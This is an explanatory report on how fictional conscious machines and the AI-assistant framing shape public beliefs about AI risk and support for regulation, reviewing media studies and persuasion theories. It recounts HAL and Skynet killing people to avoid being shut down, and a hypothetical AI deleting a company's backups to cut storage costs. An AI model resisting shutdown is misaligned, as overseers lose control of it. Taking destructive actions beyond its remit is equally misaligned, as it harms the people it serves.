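# How fictional sentient machines and the idea of AI as an assistant shape public views of AI risk

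## Two pictures of artificial intelligence

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do what people do with their minds, such as recognising a face, translating a letter or writing a program. Many people know it more from two pictures than from technical accounts. One is the conscious machine of films and novels, which has wishes of its own and often turns on its makers. The other is the helper on a phone or laptop that answers questions and carries out small tasks. Psychologists, communication researchers and political scientists have studied what each picture leads people to expect of AI, and whether either changes their support for regulation and safety measures.

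HAL 9000, the computer in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), is probably the best-known conscious machine. HAL runs a spacecraft, plays chess with the crew and talks in a soft, courteous voice. When two astronauts suspect it of an error and discuss disconnecting it, HAL reads their lips. It kills one of them outside the ship, locks the other out and cuts the life support of their hibernating colleagues. The military network Skynet reacts in a similar way in the second *Terminator* film. When it becomes self-aware, its operators panic and try to shut it down, and it fires nuclear missiles at Russia so that Russia will fire back. Other conscious machines are friendly, such as the android Data in *Star Trek*, who is a loyal officer. In this report, the sentient-machine picture covers both friendly and hostile characters, as long as the story presents them as conscious beings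 with wishes of their own.

The assistant framing presents AI as a helper that does limited tasks on request. Siri is the obvious example. Apple (2011) introduced it with the iPhone 4S as "an intelligent assistant that helps you get things done just by asking". It handled modest tasks such as making calls, sending texts, setting reminders, finding a restaurant and checking whether it would rain. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, released in 2022, brought the same role to written conversation.

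Fiction supplies both pictures of artificial intelligence, the sentient machine and the assistant. The crew of the *Enterprise* in *Star Trek: The Next Generation* talk to the ship's computer all day, mostly about minor things. Researchers Benett Axtell and Cosmin Munteanu, whose work is described in the University of Toronto's *Tea, Earl Grey, hot!*, went through 69,355 lines of the show's dialogue and found 1,372 exchanges with computers, 95 per cent of them brief and functional. For example, a character steps into the lift and names a deck without saying please or thank you. Engineers took this computer as a model. In Fortune's *The Exec Behind Amazon's Alexa* (2016), Dave Limp, then in charge of Amazon's devices, said the goal for the voice assistant Alexa was a machine that could do "exactly what the Star Trek computer did".

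Some characters start in one picture and end in the other. J.A.R.V.I.S., the software butler of the *Iron Man* films, manages a house and a suit of armour for its owner, and in later films it becomes Vision, a being with a body and a conscience. HAL is an excellent assistant in the first part of *2001: A Space Odyssey* but later kills most of the crew.

### Four properties that stories bundle

HAL and Skynet each combine four properties that need not occur together: sentience, broad capability, the ability to act on goals, and hostility. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (Caviola, 2025) defines sentience as the capacity for positive or negative subjective experience, such as happiness and suffering. Broad capability means competence at many kinds of task. Acting on goals means choosing steps towards an end and carrying them out, and hostility is the wish to harm people.

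An AI system can cause harm without sentience or hostility. Suppose a company gives a system access to its computers and asks it to cut the monthly storage bill. The system deletes the backup copies because they take up a lot of space and nobody has opened them for a year. A disk fails the next week, and the company loses its records. The system had a goal and the means to pursue it, but its instruction left out something its users cared about. A similar system running a power grid could do far more damage.

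Arthur C. Clarke's novel of *2001* explains HAL's behavior in much the same way. HAL has a general duty to report information accurately and a specific order to hide the mission's purpose from the two astronauts. It reasons that it would no longer have to lie if the crew were dead. By its co-creator's account, then, the most famous malevolent computer in cinema was given contradictory instructions. The film leaves HAL's motive open, and audiences mostly remember its red eye and calm voice.

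Sentience without danger is even easier to imagine, because it is common. A sheep, for example, can suffer but threatens nobody. A machine that could suffer but only sorted photographs would be similar, and the moral worry would be how people treated it. Caviola calls this possibility digital suffering and warns that it could occur on an enormous scale if people dismissed sentient systems as mere things.

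| | Sentient | Broadly capable | Acts on goals | Hostile | Does serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAL 9000 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Seems so in the film | Yes |
| Skynet | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Star Trek* ship's computer | Not as a rule | Yes | On request | No | Rarely |
| Siri in 2011 | No | No | One errand at a time | No | No |
| The storage system above | No | Not necessarily | Yes | No | Yes |
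| A sheep | Yes | No | Yes, simple ones | No | No |

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) states that AI with some degree of autonomy exists, and that experts agree sentient AI does not. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on why people see minds in machines, cites two surveys of expert opinion. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, conducted before ChatGPT's release, 3.39 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that current AI systems were conscious, and 82.42 per cent rejected it or leaned against it. In a later survey, the typical AI researcher put the chance that an AI with subjective experience already existed in 2024 at 1 per cent, rising to 25 per cent by 2034 and 70 per cent by 2100.

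Films about sentient machines build on an existing tendency to link autonomy with sentience. In a classic experiment that Freire and colleagues describe, people watched a short animation of moving triangles and circles and saw a social drama of pursuit, conflict, fear and escape. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* cites other work finding that people who perceive a robotic dog as autonomous also tend to perceive it as more sentient. Attributing human traits such as thought, feeling or intention to something that is not human is called anthropomorphism. It makes it easy to assume that a machine that acts also feels, even for people who have never seen a film about one.

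People can distinguish these properties when researchers ask about them separately. Psychologists who study how people attribute minds often use two dimensions: agency, which includes planning, self-control and communication, and experience, which includes pain, pleasure and hunger. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, uses finer distinctions. Respondents select the capacities they think sentience requires from a list of eight that includes emotions, self-awareness, free will and intelligence, and a separate question covers agency. The categories still overlap a little, because the list defines intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in many environments, which combines capability with goal-pursuit.

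### Why "narrow" and "assistant" are different claims

"Narrow AI" and "AI assistant" mean different things, although people often use the terms interchangeably. A narrow system does one kind of task, whereas an assistant is defined by its role, which is to help with what somebody else has decided needs doing. A program that only plays chess against people is narrow but is not an assistant, while Siri in 2011 was an assistant and fairly narrow. The role does not limit a system's range, so an assistant such as ChatGPT can discuss tax law, a rash or a line of Virgil.

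A third, newer term is "agent", meaning an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps and acts on the world, for instance by browsing, buying or writing code. Freire and colleagues prefer "agentic tool", meaning a system that can act with some autonomy while people still set its objectives and limits. Their term describes the system's ability to act without implying that it has motives or bears moral responsibility.

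In June 2026, Apple announced a rebuilt version of Siri, the product that made "assistant" a household word. The new Siri answers questions on "virtually any topic", draws on the user's messages and photographs, and takes actions across apps, such as drafting an email or editing and sharing a set of pictures (Apple, 2026). Apple released it that September and added more languages in October. The company still calls it an assistant, so people who associate the word with timers and weather forecasts now have an outdated idea of what Siri can do.

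The word "assistant" also evokes the sentient machine, because in ordinary life an assistant is a person who listens, remembers and wants to be of use. Freire and colleagues argue that once people picture a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots, which learns to produce text from vast amounts of writing) as a speaker, assistant, companion or agent, they easily apply a whole set of human social expectations to it. Comparing the model to a library stresses its dependence on what people have written, while comparing it to a junior scientist suggests understanding and initiative. The assistant framing may therefore make AI seem both less dangerous and more like a person.

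### From a portrayal to a policy preference

The worry that films frighten people about AI, and the opposite worry that friendly helpers lull them, both assume a causal chain:

portrayal → belief about what AI is → expected risk → policy preference

Someone who watches *The Terminator* might come to think of AI as something that could become conscious and form its own plans. That person would expect an attack and favour a ban on the most powerful systems. Someone who uses Siri every morning might instead think of AI as a gadget, expect problems such as wrong directions and leaked data, and favour consumer protection but see no reason to restrict research.

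Any link can fail. A viewer may enjoy films about Skynet without believing in it. Someone may believe that AI is conscious and expect it to be kind. Someone who expects disaster may still oppose regulation because they distrust the government or fear that a rival country will get ahead. The first link can also run backwards, since people who already find machines sinister may be the ones who seek out films about them. Portrayals are also only one influence among many. Caviola lists expert opinion, religion, cultural norms, economic interests and striking public events as other factors that could shape beliefs about AI sentience.

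"Support for regulation" can refer to several kinds of rules, and people may favor some while opposing others. Caviola points out that people who took AI systems to be sentient might resist some safety measures because they see giving an AI human values as brainwashing. The same people might want strict limits on how companies use such systems because they see running them without rest as a form of slavery. A film that persuaded its audience that machines have feelings could therefore weaken support for one kind of rule and strengthen support for another. A survey that asked only whether the government should regulate AI would at most show the combined effect.

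### How researchers test the links

Surveys can measure how many people hold a view and show which views tend to go together, but they cannot by themselves show which caused which. Interviews can reveal how people reason and what words they use, but a few dozen are too few to tell how common a line of reasoning is. Experiments can show cause because participants are randomly assigned to see different versions of a text or film, so any later difference between the groups must come from the version or from chance.

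Freire and colleagues review two studies that illustrate the contrast. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming found that people who credited ChatGPT with more knowledge and reasoning were more likely to take its advice, while people who credited it with more feeling were, if anything, slightly less likely to. This is useful evidence that beliefs about competence and beliefs about sentience are related to trust differently, but it doesn't show whether the belief produced the trust or good experiences with the advice produced the belief. Shaw and Nave let people consult an AI while they answered trick questions, and varied whether its recommendations were right. Accurate advice improved people's scores and faulty advice lowered them. Because the researchers controlled the advice, there is little doubt that it caused the change in scores.

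In a panel survey, researchers question the same people more than once. Suppose 40 per cent of the public fear AI in one year and 40 per cent two years later. With two separate samples, researchers might conclude that no one had changed their mind. With a panel, they might find that a fifth of the public had, half of them in each direction. They could also check whether the people who became less afraid were those who had started using an AI assistant between the surveys. Such a pattern would strengthen the argument that using an assistant reduces fear, but it would not prove it, because something else in those people's lives may have changed too.

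A frame is a way of presenting an issue that stresses some considerations over others. The social progress frame presents AI as solving problems and improving lives, while the Pandora's box frame presents it as something that may escape control and end in disaster. Both can be consistent with the facts, and a framing experiment gives each one to a different group. In a priming experiment, the researcher brings an idea to mind just before asking a question, for example by showing half of the respondents a still from *The Terminator*, and then compares the two halves' answers. Unlike a frame, which interprets the issue, a prime may contain no argument at all. Neither design measures the effect of twenty years of films, and the comparison group has usually seen the films too.

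The size of a difference matters as much as its existence. Researchers often report it as an effect size, d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread (the standard deviation) of individual answers. If answers on a seven-point scale of worry have a spread of 1.5 points and one group averages 0.3 points higher, then d = 0.3 / 1.5 = 0.2, which is small by convention. The two groups' answers overlap almost entirely. If the answers follow a bell curve, a random member of the more worried group would score higher than a random member of the other group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups were identical.

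Effects also shrink as they pass through several steps. In a hypothetical example, a film shifts beliefs about AI by 0.3 of a standard deviation, each standard deviation of belief shifts expected risk by 0.4, and each standard deviation of expected risk shifts policy preference by 0.4. If the film affects the preference only through these steps, the total effect is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 0.05. An experiment needs roughly 400 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.2, but more than 6,000 in each for an effect of 0.05. A smaller study could therefore miss a real change in support for regulation.

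## How films, news and companies portray AI

To test whether portrayals of AI change what people believe, researchers first need to know how films, newspapers and advertisements portray it. They use content analysis, which means collecting a sample of stories, articles or pictures and having trained readers (coders) sort each item into a set of categories. Two coders usually code some of the same items separately so that the researchers can check how often they agree. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, is 1 when the coders always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

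The choice of sample affects a study's findings at least as much as the coding does. Critics who pick out memorable robots will get a different result from a researcher who draws newspaper articles at random, and such differences in sampling explain some apparent contradictions in this literature.

### Machines in fiction

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal's *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019) surveys 300 works of fiction and nonfiction and identifies four hopes, each paired with a fear. People hope that AI will give them much longer lives (immortality) but fear losing their identity in the process (inhumanity). They hope for a life free of work (ease) but fear becoming redundant (obsolescence). They hope that machines will fulfil their desires (gratification) but fear that humans will no longer need one another (alienation). They hope for power over others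 (dominance) but fear that AI will turn against them (uprising).

Each hope can become its paired fear when people lose control. A robot that does all the cooking offers ease as long as its owner could manage without it, but once the owner can't, the situation is closer to obsolescence. The idea of AI as an assistant fits mostly under ease and gratification, while Skynet is an example of uprising, the best-known AI plot and one of the eight themes. The scheme covers the range of what people have imagined, but it doesn't measure how common each theme is, including uprising.

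Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022), in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, came closer to a count. With six critics and one writer from the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers of Japan, they assembled 115 fictional AI systems, the oldest from 1912 and the newest from 2019. Two experts rated the systems on traits such as friendliness and consciousness, in five steps from 0 to 1. An animal-shaped machine, for example, scored 0.25 for human shape. The raters agreed well (kappa was 0.86). A statistical procedure that groups items with similar scores then produced four types, with these average ratings:

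| Type | Number | Example | Friendliness | Consciousness | Physical body | Human shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 46 | Astro Boy | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Buddy | 26 | HAL 9000 | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| Infrastructure | 25 | Skynet | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Machine | 18 | Robot Mother in "The Mechanical Mice" | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.94 | 0.17 |

Conscious machines are the norm in this sample. The three types that average above 0.8 for consciousness contain 97 of the 115 systems. Most of the machines are not hostile. Even the infrastructure type, which includes Skynet, averages 0.82 for friendliness, because most of its members manage buildings and other facilities peacefully. Housework is the most common job among the human-type characters, although only 11 of the 46 do it. The buddy type scores lowest for friendliness, and its most common job is military. Most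 of the machines have bodies, but only the human type usually looks like a person.

The eighteen systems of the machine type have almost no consciousness or language and typically do one job. According to Osawa and colleagues, they still often damage human society because they are inflexible. Fiction therefore includes accidents in which a system does harm without feeling or wanting anything, though the machine type is the smallest group in this collection.

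These shares describe a sample picked by experts, not fiction as a whole. The experts chose systems for variety, social impact and uniqueness, and when a story had several AIs, they took the most unusual one. Of the 115 systems, 93 first appeared in novels and only seven in films. Nearly half come from Japan, and the researchers warn that some results may reflect a Japanese background. Someone who knows AI mainly from Hollywood has seen a different mix, quite possibly a more hostile one.

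Experts on AI remember the hostile machines. In interviews for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), they mentioned *The Terminator* most often and HAL next. One said the standard story is about a humanoid robot that is either a servant or a killer. This need not conflict with the Japanese collection, because a few very successful films can dominate what people recall even if most fictional machines are harmless.

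### What newspapers write about

For *From Skynet to Siri*, Obozintsev (2018) searched three American newspapers and the news channel CNN for items from 2007 to 2017 with "artificial intelligence" in the headline or opening. Of the 632 items found, Obozintsev randomly selected a tenth from each outlet, 64 in all. Each item could contain more than one of eight frames that researchers had already used for other scientific topics.

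The social progress frame appeared in 43 of the 64 items and the Pandora's box frame in 21. (The thesis gives the first share as 57 per cent, but 43 out of 64 is 67 per cent.) Twenty items presented AI as a race between companies or countries. The Pandora's box count is less reliable than the social progress count because agreement between coders (kappa) was low when a second coder checked a fifth of the sample.

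Most of the journalists' writing about AI did not mention films, and only nine items referred to fictional AI. *The Terminator* came up four times, typically in stories about autonomous weapons, and HAL three times, in stories about machines that sound or think like people. Five of the nine items used the Pandora's box frame. Journalists thus drew on frightening films when they wrote about frightening uses of AI.

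*Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019), a larger study of the same period, found a similar pattern. It sampled 399 articles that five newspapers published between January 2009 and September 2018. The main topic was business in 143 articles, science and technology in 96, threats in 34 and science fiction in 15 (less than 4 per cent). About 53 per cent of the articles mentioned a benefit of AI and 48 per cent mentioned a risk.

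The risks raised most often were technical shortcomings, lost jobs and threats to privacy. Articles discussed misuse and job losses in more detail than threats to human existence or runaway technology, which they tended to raise vaguely. Chuan and colleagues used "Pandora's box" more narrowly than Obozintsev, for unforeseeable risks only, and counted runaway technology separately. Their "Pandora's box" figures are therefore not comparable with the 21 items above.

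The people these articles cited probably help to explain their tone. Nearly 65 per cent cited someone from a company, and 29 per cent cited a scientist. Business stories were also the most likely to mention benefits but no risks. But the share of articles that touched on ethics rose from 8 per cent in 2017 to 27 per cent in 2018.

Both studies end before ChatGPT's release. For a longer view, Fast and Horvitz (2017) analysed thirty years of *The New York Times*. According to *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), they found growing concern about losing control of AI alongside hope for benefits in areas such as healthcare. *Media's Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, which covers 166 articles in three American newspapers from 2014 to 2023, reports that coverage balanced benefits and ethical problems.

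To compare coverage across regions, Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, collected 8,924 articles about AI published from January 2022 to September 2024 by twelve English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They had two language models state the moral of each story in a sentence and reduce it to keywords. For a sample of 100 articles, human readers judged one model's keywords at least moderately relevant 96 per cent of the time and the other's 82 per cent of the time.

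The morals of North American stories tended to be about scepticism, risk, exploitation and greed, while those from the other regions were more often about development, prosperity or working together. About 33 per cent of North American AI stories were negative, compared with 13 to 15 per cent elsewhere. To check whether North American journalists were especially afraid of AI, the researchers added 4,000 articles that mentioned AI but were about something else. In North America, 41 per cent of these were negative. Newspapers there were more negative in general, and if anything slightly less negative about AI than about other subjects.

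When the researchers adjusted for how negative each article was, the gap in cautionary morals between North America and the other regions shrank from 15.1 percentage points to 5.0. Most of the gap is therefore associated with more negative reporting in general. The contrast can be even sharper where the state influences the press. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, cites an analysis of Chinese state-aligned media that found much national pride and almost no talk of risk.

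### What the pictures show

Critics of AI news coverage complain more about the pictures than the text. In the Reuters Institute's *What's wrong with the robots?*, Maggie Mustaklem of the Oxford Internet Institute compares illustrating an article on language models with a robot to illustrating an article on apples with a photograph of a pear. Mustaklem blames the stock photo libraries that journalists on deadline turn to, which offer images of blue brains, lines of code and cyborgs that have changed little in decades.

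The Better Images of AI project tries to change that supply. It opened a free image library in December 2021, with pictures that artists made as alternatives. Dihal and Duarte (2023), in *Better Images of AI*, the project's guide, drew on workshops and discussions with more than 100 people from technology, the media, research and the arts. They advise against eight clichés:

- the colour blue
- descending code, as in *The Matrix*
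- the human brain
- science fiction references
- white robots
- white men in suits
- machines that look human
- variations on Michelangelo's *The Creation of Adam*, usually with a robot hand

They recommend pictures that show what a particular system can do and the people who make or use it. For an article on AI in farming, a picture of a farm may be better than any picture of AI. They object to images of humanlike robots mainly because these suggest that a system acts of its own free will, which hides the people responsible for it.

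The guide describes what is wrong with these images but not how often newspapers print them. Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues counted them in six German newspapers and magazines for *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?* (2025). They collected 818 images from every illustrated article with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in its headline or subtitle, published in 2019 or in the year after ChatGPT's release. Coders recorded the main things visible in each image, so one image could count as showing both a human and a robot.

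Humans made up 44 per cent of the objects that coders identified in images illustrating articles about AI in 2019, and 45 per cent in 2022/23. They were mostly people featured in the story, often scientists, managers or artists. Robots fell from 16 to 7 per cent of the objects, while computers rose from 9 to 13 per cent. In the later period, the coders found 67 robots in 668 images, so at most about one image in ten contained a robot. Only 8 per cent of articles on generative AI, which produces text or pictures, were illustrated with a robot.

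The robots that did appear were nearly all humanoid, and they often represented AI in general in articles that discussed no particular system. The critics therefore describe the stereotype correctly but overestimate how often these newspapers used it. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT gave journalists something else to show, because readers now knew what a chatbot looked like and would recognise a picture of the screen.

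Six serious German publications do not represent all news. An automated study cited by Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues found that robots were the most common type of image in articles from the website AI Topics, and became more common between 2015 and 2019. A study of news photographs found people in 72 per cent of AI images in *The New York Times* and 85 per cent in *China Daily*, but pictures of AI applications typically showed a humanoid robot. Search engines may be worse than news outlets. A Google Images search for "artificial intelligence", reproduced in an essay on AIhub, returned brains, blue backgrounds and white humanoid robots.

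These results fit together fairly well. People who search for pictures of AI in general get robots, and so do websites that need a generic illustration. A newspaper with a story about a company or a scientist can instead print a photograph of the company's founder or of the scientist at work. The newspapers in these counts therefore did not show mostly robots and Terminators, contrary to what some people believe about news, although other websites may. None of the image counts covers 2024 or later, when newsrooms could generate their own pictures with AI.

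### How companies sell the assistant

Companies have presented AI as a helpful servant, and their portrayal has been at least as consistent as that of film-makers. The evidence comes from a history of well-known products, not a random sample of advertisements.

Apple's 1987 concept film *Knowledge Navigator* is the classic portrayal of AI as an assistant, made long before the company had a similar product to sell. A professor opens a folding tablet, and a software assistant appears on the screen as a young man in a bow tie. He reads out the professor's messages and appointments, finds research for a lecture on deforestation in the Amazon, and takes a call from the professor's mother. The assistant has a face, a voice and good manners, but the film doesn't address whether he minds the work.

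Siri grew out of CALO, a research programme that the US Department of Defense funded in the 2000s. The organisers chose that name partly because it resembles the Latin *calonis*, a soldier's servant. When Apple put Siri on the iPhone in 2011, the assistant had a first name and a voice, and referred to itself as "I". Apple's website described Siri as if it were a person who "understands what you say, knows what you mean, and even talks back", although it could only do small tasks.

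Amazon and Microsoft followed in 2014. Amazon called its assistant Alexa, a woman's name that also recalls the ancient library of Alexandria. Microsoft named its assistant Cortana after a sentient AI character in the *Halo* video games and hired the same actress to voice the American version. In 2016, Google used a job title instead of a first name for Google Assistant, but it also spoke aloud and called itself "I".

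Most of these assistants had female voices by default, at least in American English. Mark West, Rebecca Kraut and Han Ei Chew criticised this in *I'd Blush If I Could* (2019), a report for UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture. The title is Siri's former reply to a sexist insult. They argued that an obliging female voice that tolerates abuse reinforces the idea that women are there to serve, and recommended that companies stop making assistants female by default. In 2021 Apple began asking English-speaking users to choose a voice when they set up a device.

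ChatGPT had a technical name and at first no voice. In its 2022 announcement, OpenAI nevertheless described it as conversing with users, and said it could "admit its mistakes" and challenge a user's false assumptions. Typical replies also combined the images of AI as a sentient machine and as an assistant by denying sentience in the first person, as in "as an AI language model, I don't have feelings."

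When OpenAI demonstrated a more expressive spoken ChatGPT in May 2024, its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted the single word "her", an apparent reference to the film *Her* (2013), in which a lonely man falls in love with an operating system voiced by Scarlett Johansson. Johansson, who had turned down an offer to voice ChatGPT, complained that one of its voices sounded strikingly like hers. OpenAI said the voice belonged to another actress but withdrew it.

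The name "Copilot" implies more competence than "assistant" does but still reassures users that they are in control, since a copilot can fly the plane while the captain remains in charge. The software company GitHub introduced its coding tool of that name in 2021 as "your AI pair programmer", and its owner, Microsoft, extended the name to office software in 2023 as "your copilot for work". Amazon kept the older assistant style when it announced a rebuilt Alexa in February 2025, writing that "she helps you get things done".

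The personal agents of 2026 can do more. OpenAI launched its agents, called Dots, in September and in December opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. As Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026), they can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user has connected, sometimes on their own initiative. Facebook's owner, Meta, has a rival agent called Muse. According to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026), more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts in its first month and a half.

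The first version of Siri responded only to requests. An agent that buys something before anyone asks is still a helper, but the user no longer approves each task. The assistant framing now fits this kind of agent least well, because it has always rested on the idea that the user decides and the machine carries out the decision. The names "Dots" and "Muse" are not job titles either, although a muse does inspire another person's work.

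### From what is on offer to what people take in

Content analysis measures what is available to an audience. It gives an article the same weight however many people read it, and coders read more carefully than someone glancing at a phone. One of Obozintsev's 64 items was a *Washington Post* article about film-recommendation software, headlined "Movie Tips from Your Robot Overlords". The coding sheet records a film reference and a social progress frame, but not whether readers laughed at the headline, came away associating AI slightly more with overlords, or went straight to the film tips.

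People may not see AI assistants the way companies portray them. An advertisement may present Alexa as "she" to people who think of it as a kitchen timer. Chuan and colleagues state that they do not assume news coverage causes public opinion. *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction* (2026), a review of the research on fiction, concludes that science fiction gives people a shared frame of reference for thinking about AI, but that its effect on lay audiences is not linear and depends heavily on context.

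## Theories of influence and the dispute over which picture misleads

Content analysis does not explain how a film or an advertisement could change people's beliefs. Psychologists and communication researchers have several explanations, most of them developed for crime dramas, health campaigns and advertising. *Learning From Fiction* (2009), which applies such research to nanotechnology and biotechnology, argues that stories can alter beliefs about which developments are likely, how the risks compare with the benefits, and which outcomes are desirable. Those beliefs then affect support for regulation and funding, sometimes in ways that have little to do with the decision at hand.

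People who agree that stories shape public views of AI risk still disagree about which picture of AI does the harm. Some blame the picture of AI as a conscious robot and others blame the picture of it as a friendly helper, though each also has defenders.

### Cultivation: years of similar stories

In the 1970s the American communication researcher George Gerbner and his colleagues coded years of television programmes and found that violence was their most common element. They then compared heavy and light viewers. According to *Cultivation Theory* (Callanan and Rosenberger, 2017), the heavy viewers were more afraid of crime, thought it more common than it was and trusted other people less. Gerbner called this outlook the mean-world view. In his theory, people absorb it from patterns that recur across most programmes over many years, not from any single programme.

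Gerbner's group later added that heavy viewing makes people from different backgrounds more alike in their opinions (mainstreaming), and that a portrayal has more effect on viewers whose own lives resemble it (resonance). Critics objected that something else could explain the link between viewing and belief. For instance, a person who is afraid to go out at night may stay in and watch television. The link is also weak. Across five decades of studies the correlation is about 0.1, so viewing accounts for roughly 1 per cent of the variation in beliefs.

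Cultivation theory predicts that people who watch more science fiction will hold views of AI closer to its most common portrayal on screen, whichever titles they have seen. Most machines in the collection that Osawa and colleagues assembled were conscious and most were friendly, so long exposure to such fiction should lead people to expect feelings from AI more than violence. Long exposure to Hollywood films might lead them to expect both.

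A story's ending may also affect what viewers believe. *Narrative Transportation* (Green and Appel, 2024) cites a study that linked watching crime fiction with a stronger belief that the world is just, presumably because fictional culprits usually get caught. By the same logic, films in which a few brave people defeat the machine could teach viewers that AI is dangerous but beatable.

Banks (2020), in *Optimus Primed*, tested part of the theory on 410 American adults. They described what a robot is, what it looks like and how it works, and named as many robot characters as they could remember. They then watched a video of a real humanoid robot. The number of characters they named predicted neither their descriptions nor how they judged the robot in the video, but the reported degrees of freedom imply that these analyses included only 49 people, too few to rule out a small effect. In an analysis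 of nearly the whole sample, people who remembered characters as good and sympathetic were slightly more willing to trust the real robot and work with it. The study is only an indirect test of cultivation, because the number of characters people remember is a poor measure of how many hours they spent watching.

### Transportation: absorption in one story

Cultivation takes years, but Melanie Green and Timothy Brock (2000) proposed a mechanism that could work in a single evening. *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* defines transportation as absorption in a story, with attention, feeling and mental images all focused on its events. The paper compares a reader to a traveller who loses touch with some facts about home and returns slightly changed. An absorbed reader is less inclined to argue with the story, experiences its events more like real ones and grows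 attached to its characters, whose views then carry more weight.

They measured absorption with a 15-item questionnaire, which included statements about picturing the events and about the reader's mind wandering. In three of their four experiments, people read a true account of a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. Readers who were more absorbed held beliefs closer to those the story implied. Labelling a story as fact or fiction generally made no difference. If the same is true of stories about AI, reminding viewers that *The Terminator* is only a film will do little to reduce its influence.

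Absorbed readers may differ from bored ones in other ways, so the researchers also tried to change absorption directly. They asked some readers to look for words that a ten-year-old might not understand. These readers were less absorbed, and their beliefs moved less towards the story's. But looking for hard words also leaves less attention for the plot, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of absorption. Attempts to increase absorption above normal have mostly failed, according to Green and Appel.

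Their review also helps predict which ideas people will take from a film. Readers tend to adopt a story's general claims but not the details specific to its invented world. Hardly anyone should leave a *Terminator* film believing that Skynet exists, but some may leave believing that a self-aware machine would fight to stay switched on. It is less clear how long such ideas last. Studies that followed people over time found that stories had more lasting effects than other messages on attitudes, intentions and behaviour, but not significantly more lasting effects on beliefs.

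### Ease of recall: the example that comes to mind

People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. A 1978 American study seemed to demonstrate it. Participants estimated the annual deaths from 41 causes, and the researchers concluded that participants overestimated dramatic causes, such as tornadoes and murder, and underestimated quiet ones, such as diabetes. Newspaper coverage had the same bias, which suggested that the news had distorted people's estimates.

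Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, reanalysed those data and similar data from Germany and Switzerland, covering 204 participants in all. The media over-reported dramatic deaths in all three countries, but participants' estimates showed a reliable bias only in the original American study. Further analysis suggested that people relied more on deaths among their own acquaintances than on the news. Pachur compared rankings of the causes of death, a method that can miss smaller distortions, but the results still weaken the common claim that people fear whatever the media show them.

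It is hard to say how far this applies to AI. Nobody knows anyone killed by a superintelligence (a machine far more capable than any person), so people have no experience of their own to draw on. They might fall back on films, or they might recognise that films are a bad source and ignore them. If ease of recall does matter, showing people a still from *The Terminator* just before a question should make them rate AI as more dangerous, and the effect should fade quickly. Using assistants should make AI seem less dangerous, because someone who has asked a phone about the weather a thousand times can easily remember AI being harmless.

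Ease of recall may also explain part of cultivation. Green and Appel note that cultivation effects are weaker when researchers encourage people to think carefully before answering, as one would expect if heavy viewers relied partly on whatever came to mind first.

### Fiction as a resource for conversation

People also use films to talk about AI, whether or not the films have changed their minds. In *A Conversation on AI, Science Fiction, and Work*, Määttä, Bodén and Godhe quote the critic Karl-Heinz Steinmüller, who called science fiction "a unique medium for discussing science and technology". A viewer of a robot-dog video might mention Skynet as a joke, a campaigner might mention it to argue for a ban on autonomous weapons, and an engineer might mention it to suggest that the campaigner's fears come from films.

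On this account, people with opposite opinions should often refer to films, so counting the references should do little to identify who is afraid. Interviews are the natural way to study this, because a researcher can ask people what they meant by a reference.

| Account | What changes beliefs or talk | What researchers should find | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultivation | Years of similar stories | Heavier viewers hold views closer to the usual screen AI | No link with viewing once age, education and earlier fears are taken into account |
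| Transportation | Absorption in one story | Absorbed viewers change more, even when they know the story is invented | Absorbed and bored viewers change equally |
| Ease of recall | A vivid example that comes to mind | A reminder of a film briefly raises estimates of danger | A reminder makes no difference |
| Resource for talk | References that everyone understands | People with opposite views cite the same films | People who cite a film nearly all share one view |

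More than one account can be right, because the same film might absorb a viewer, come to mind a week later during a survey, and give them a joke to tell at work.

### Does science fiction make people fear the wrong machine?

Isabella Hermann thinks people take fictional AI too literally. Hermann argues in *Artificial intelligence in fiction* (2021) that storytellers give machines bodies, wishes and feelings because drama needs characters. In *Ex Machina* (2014), for example, an actress plays the robot Ava because the plot requires a man to fall in love with her. Hermann reads such machines as metaphors. HAL can stand for an organisation that cannot admit its mistakes, and the robot servants in *I, Robot* can stand for enslaved or exploited people.

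A viewer who misses the metaphor may expect a robot with a will of its own and overlook what companies and governments already do with AI, such as scoring, nudging and watching people. Hermann borrows the term "sociotechnical blindness" for forgetting the people who build, run and supervise a system. She extends the point to friendly machines, since sympathy for the robot boy in Steven Spielberg's *A.I.* may lead to a debate about robot rights while the workers who label data and filter violent material for real systems get little attention.

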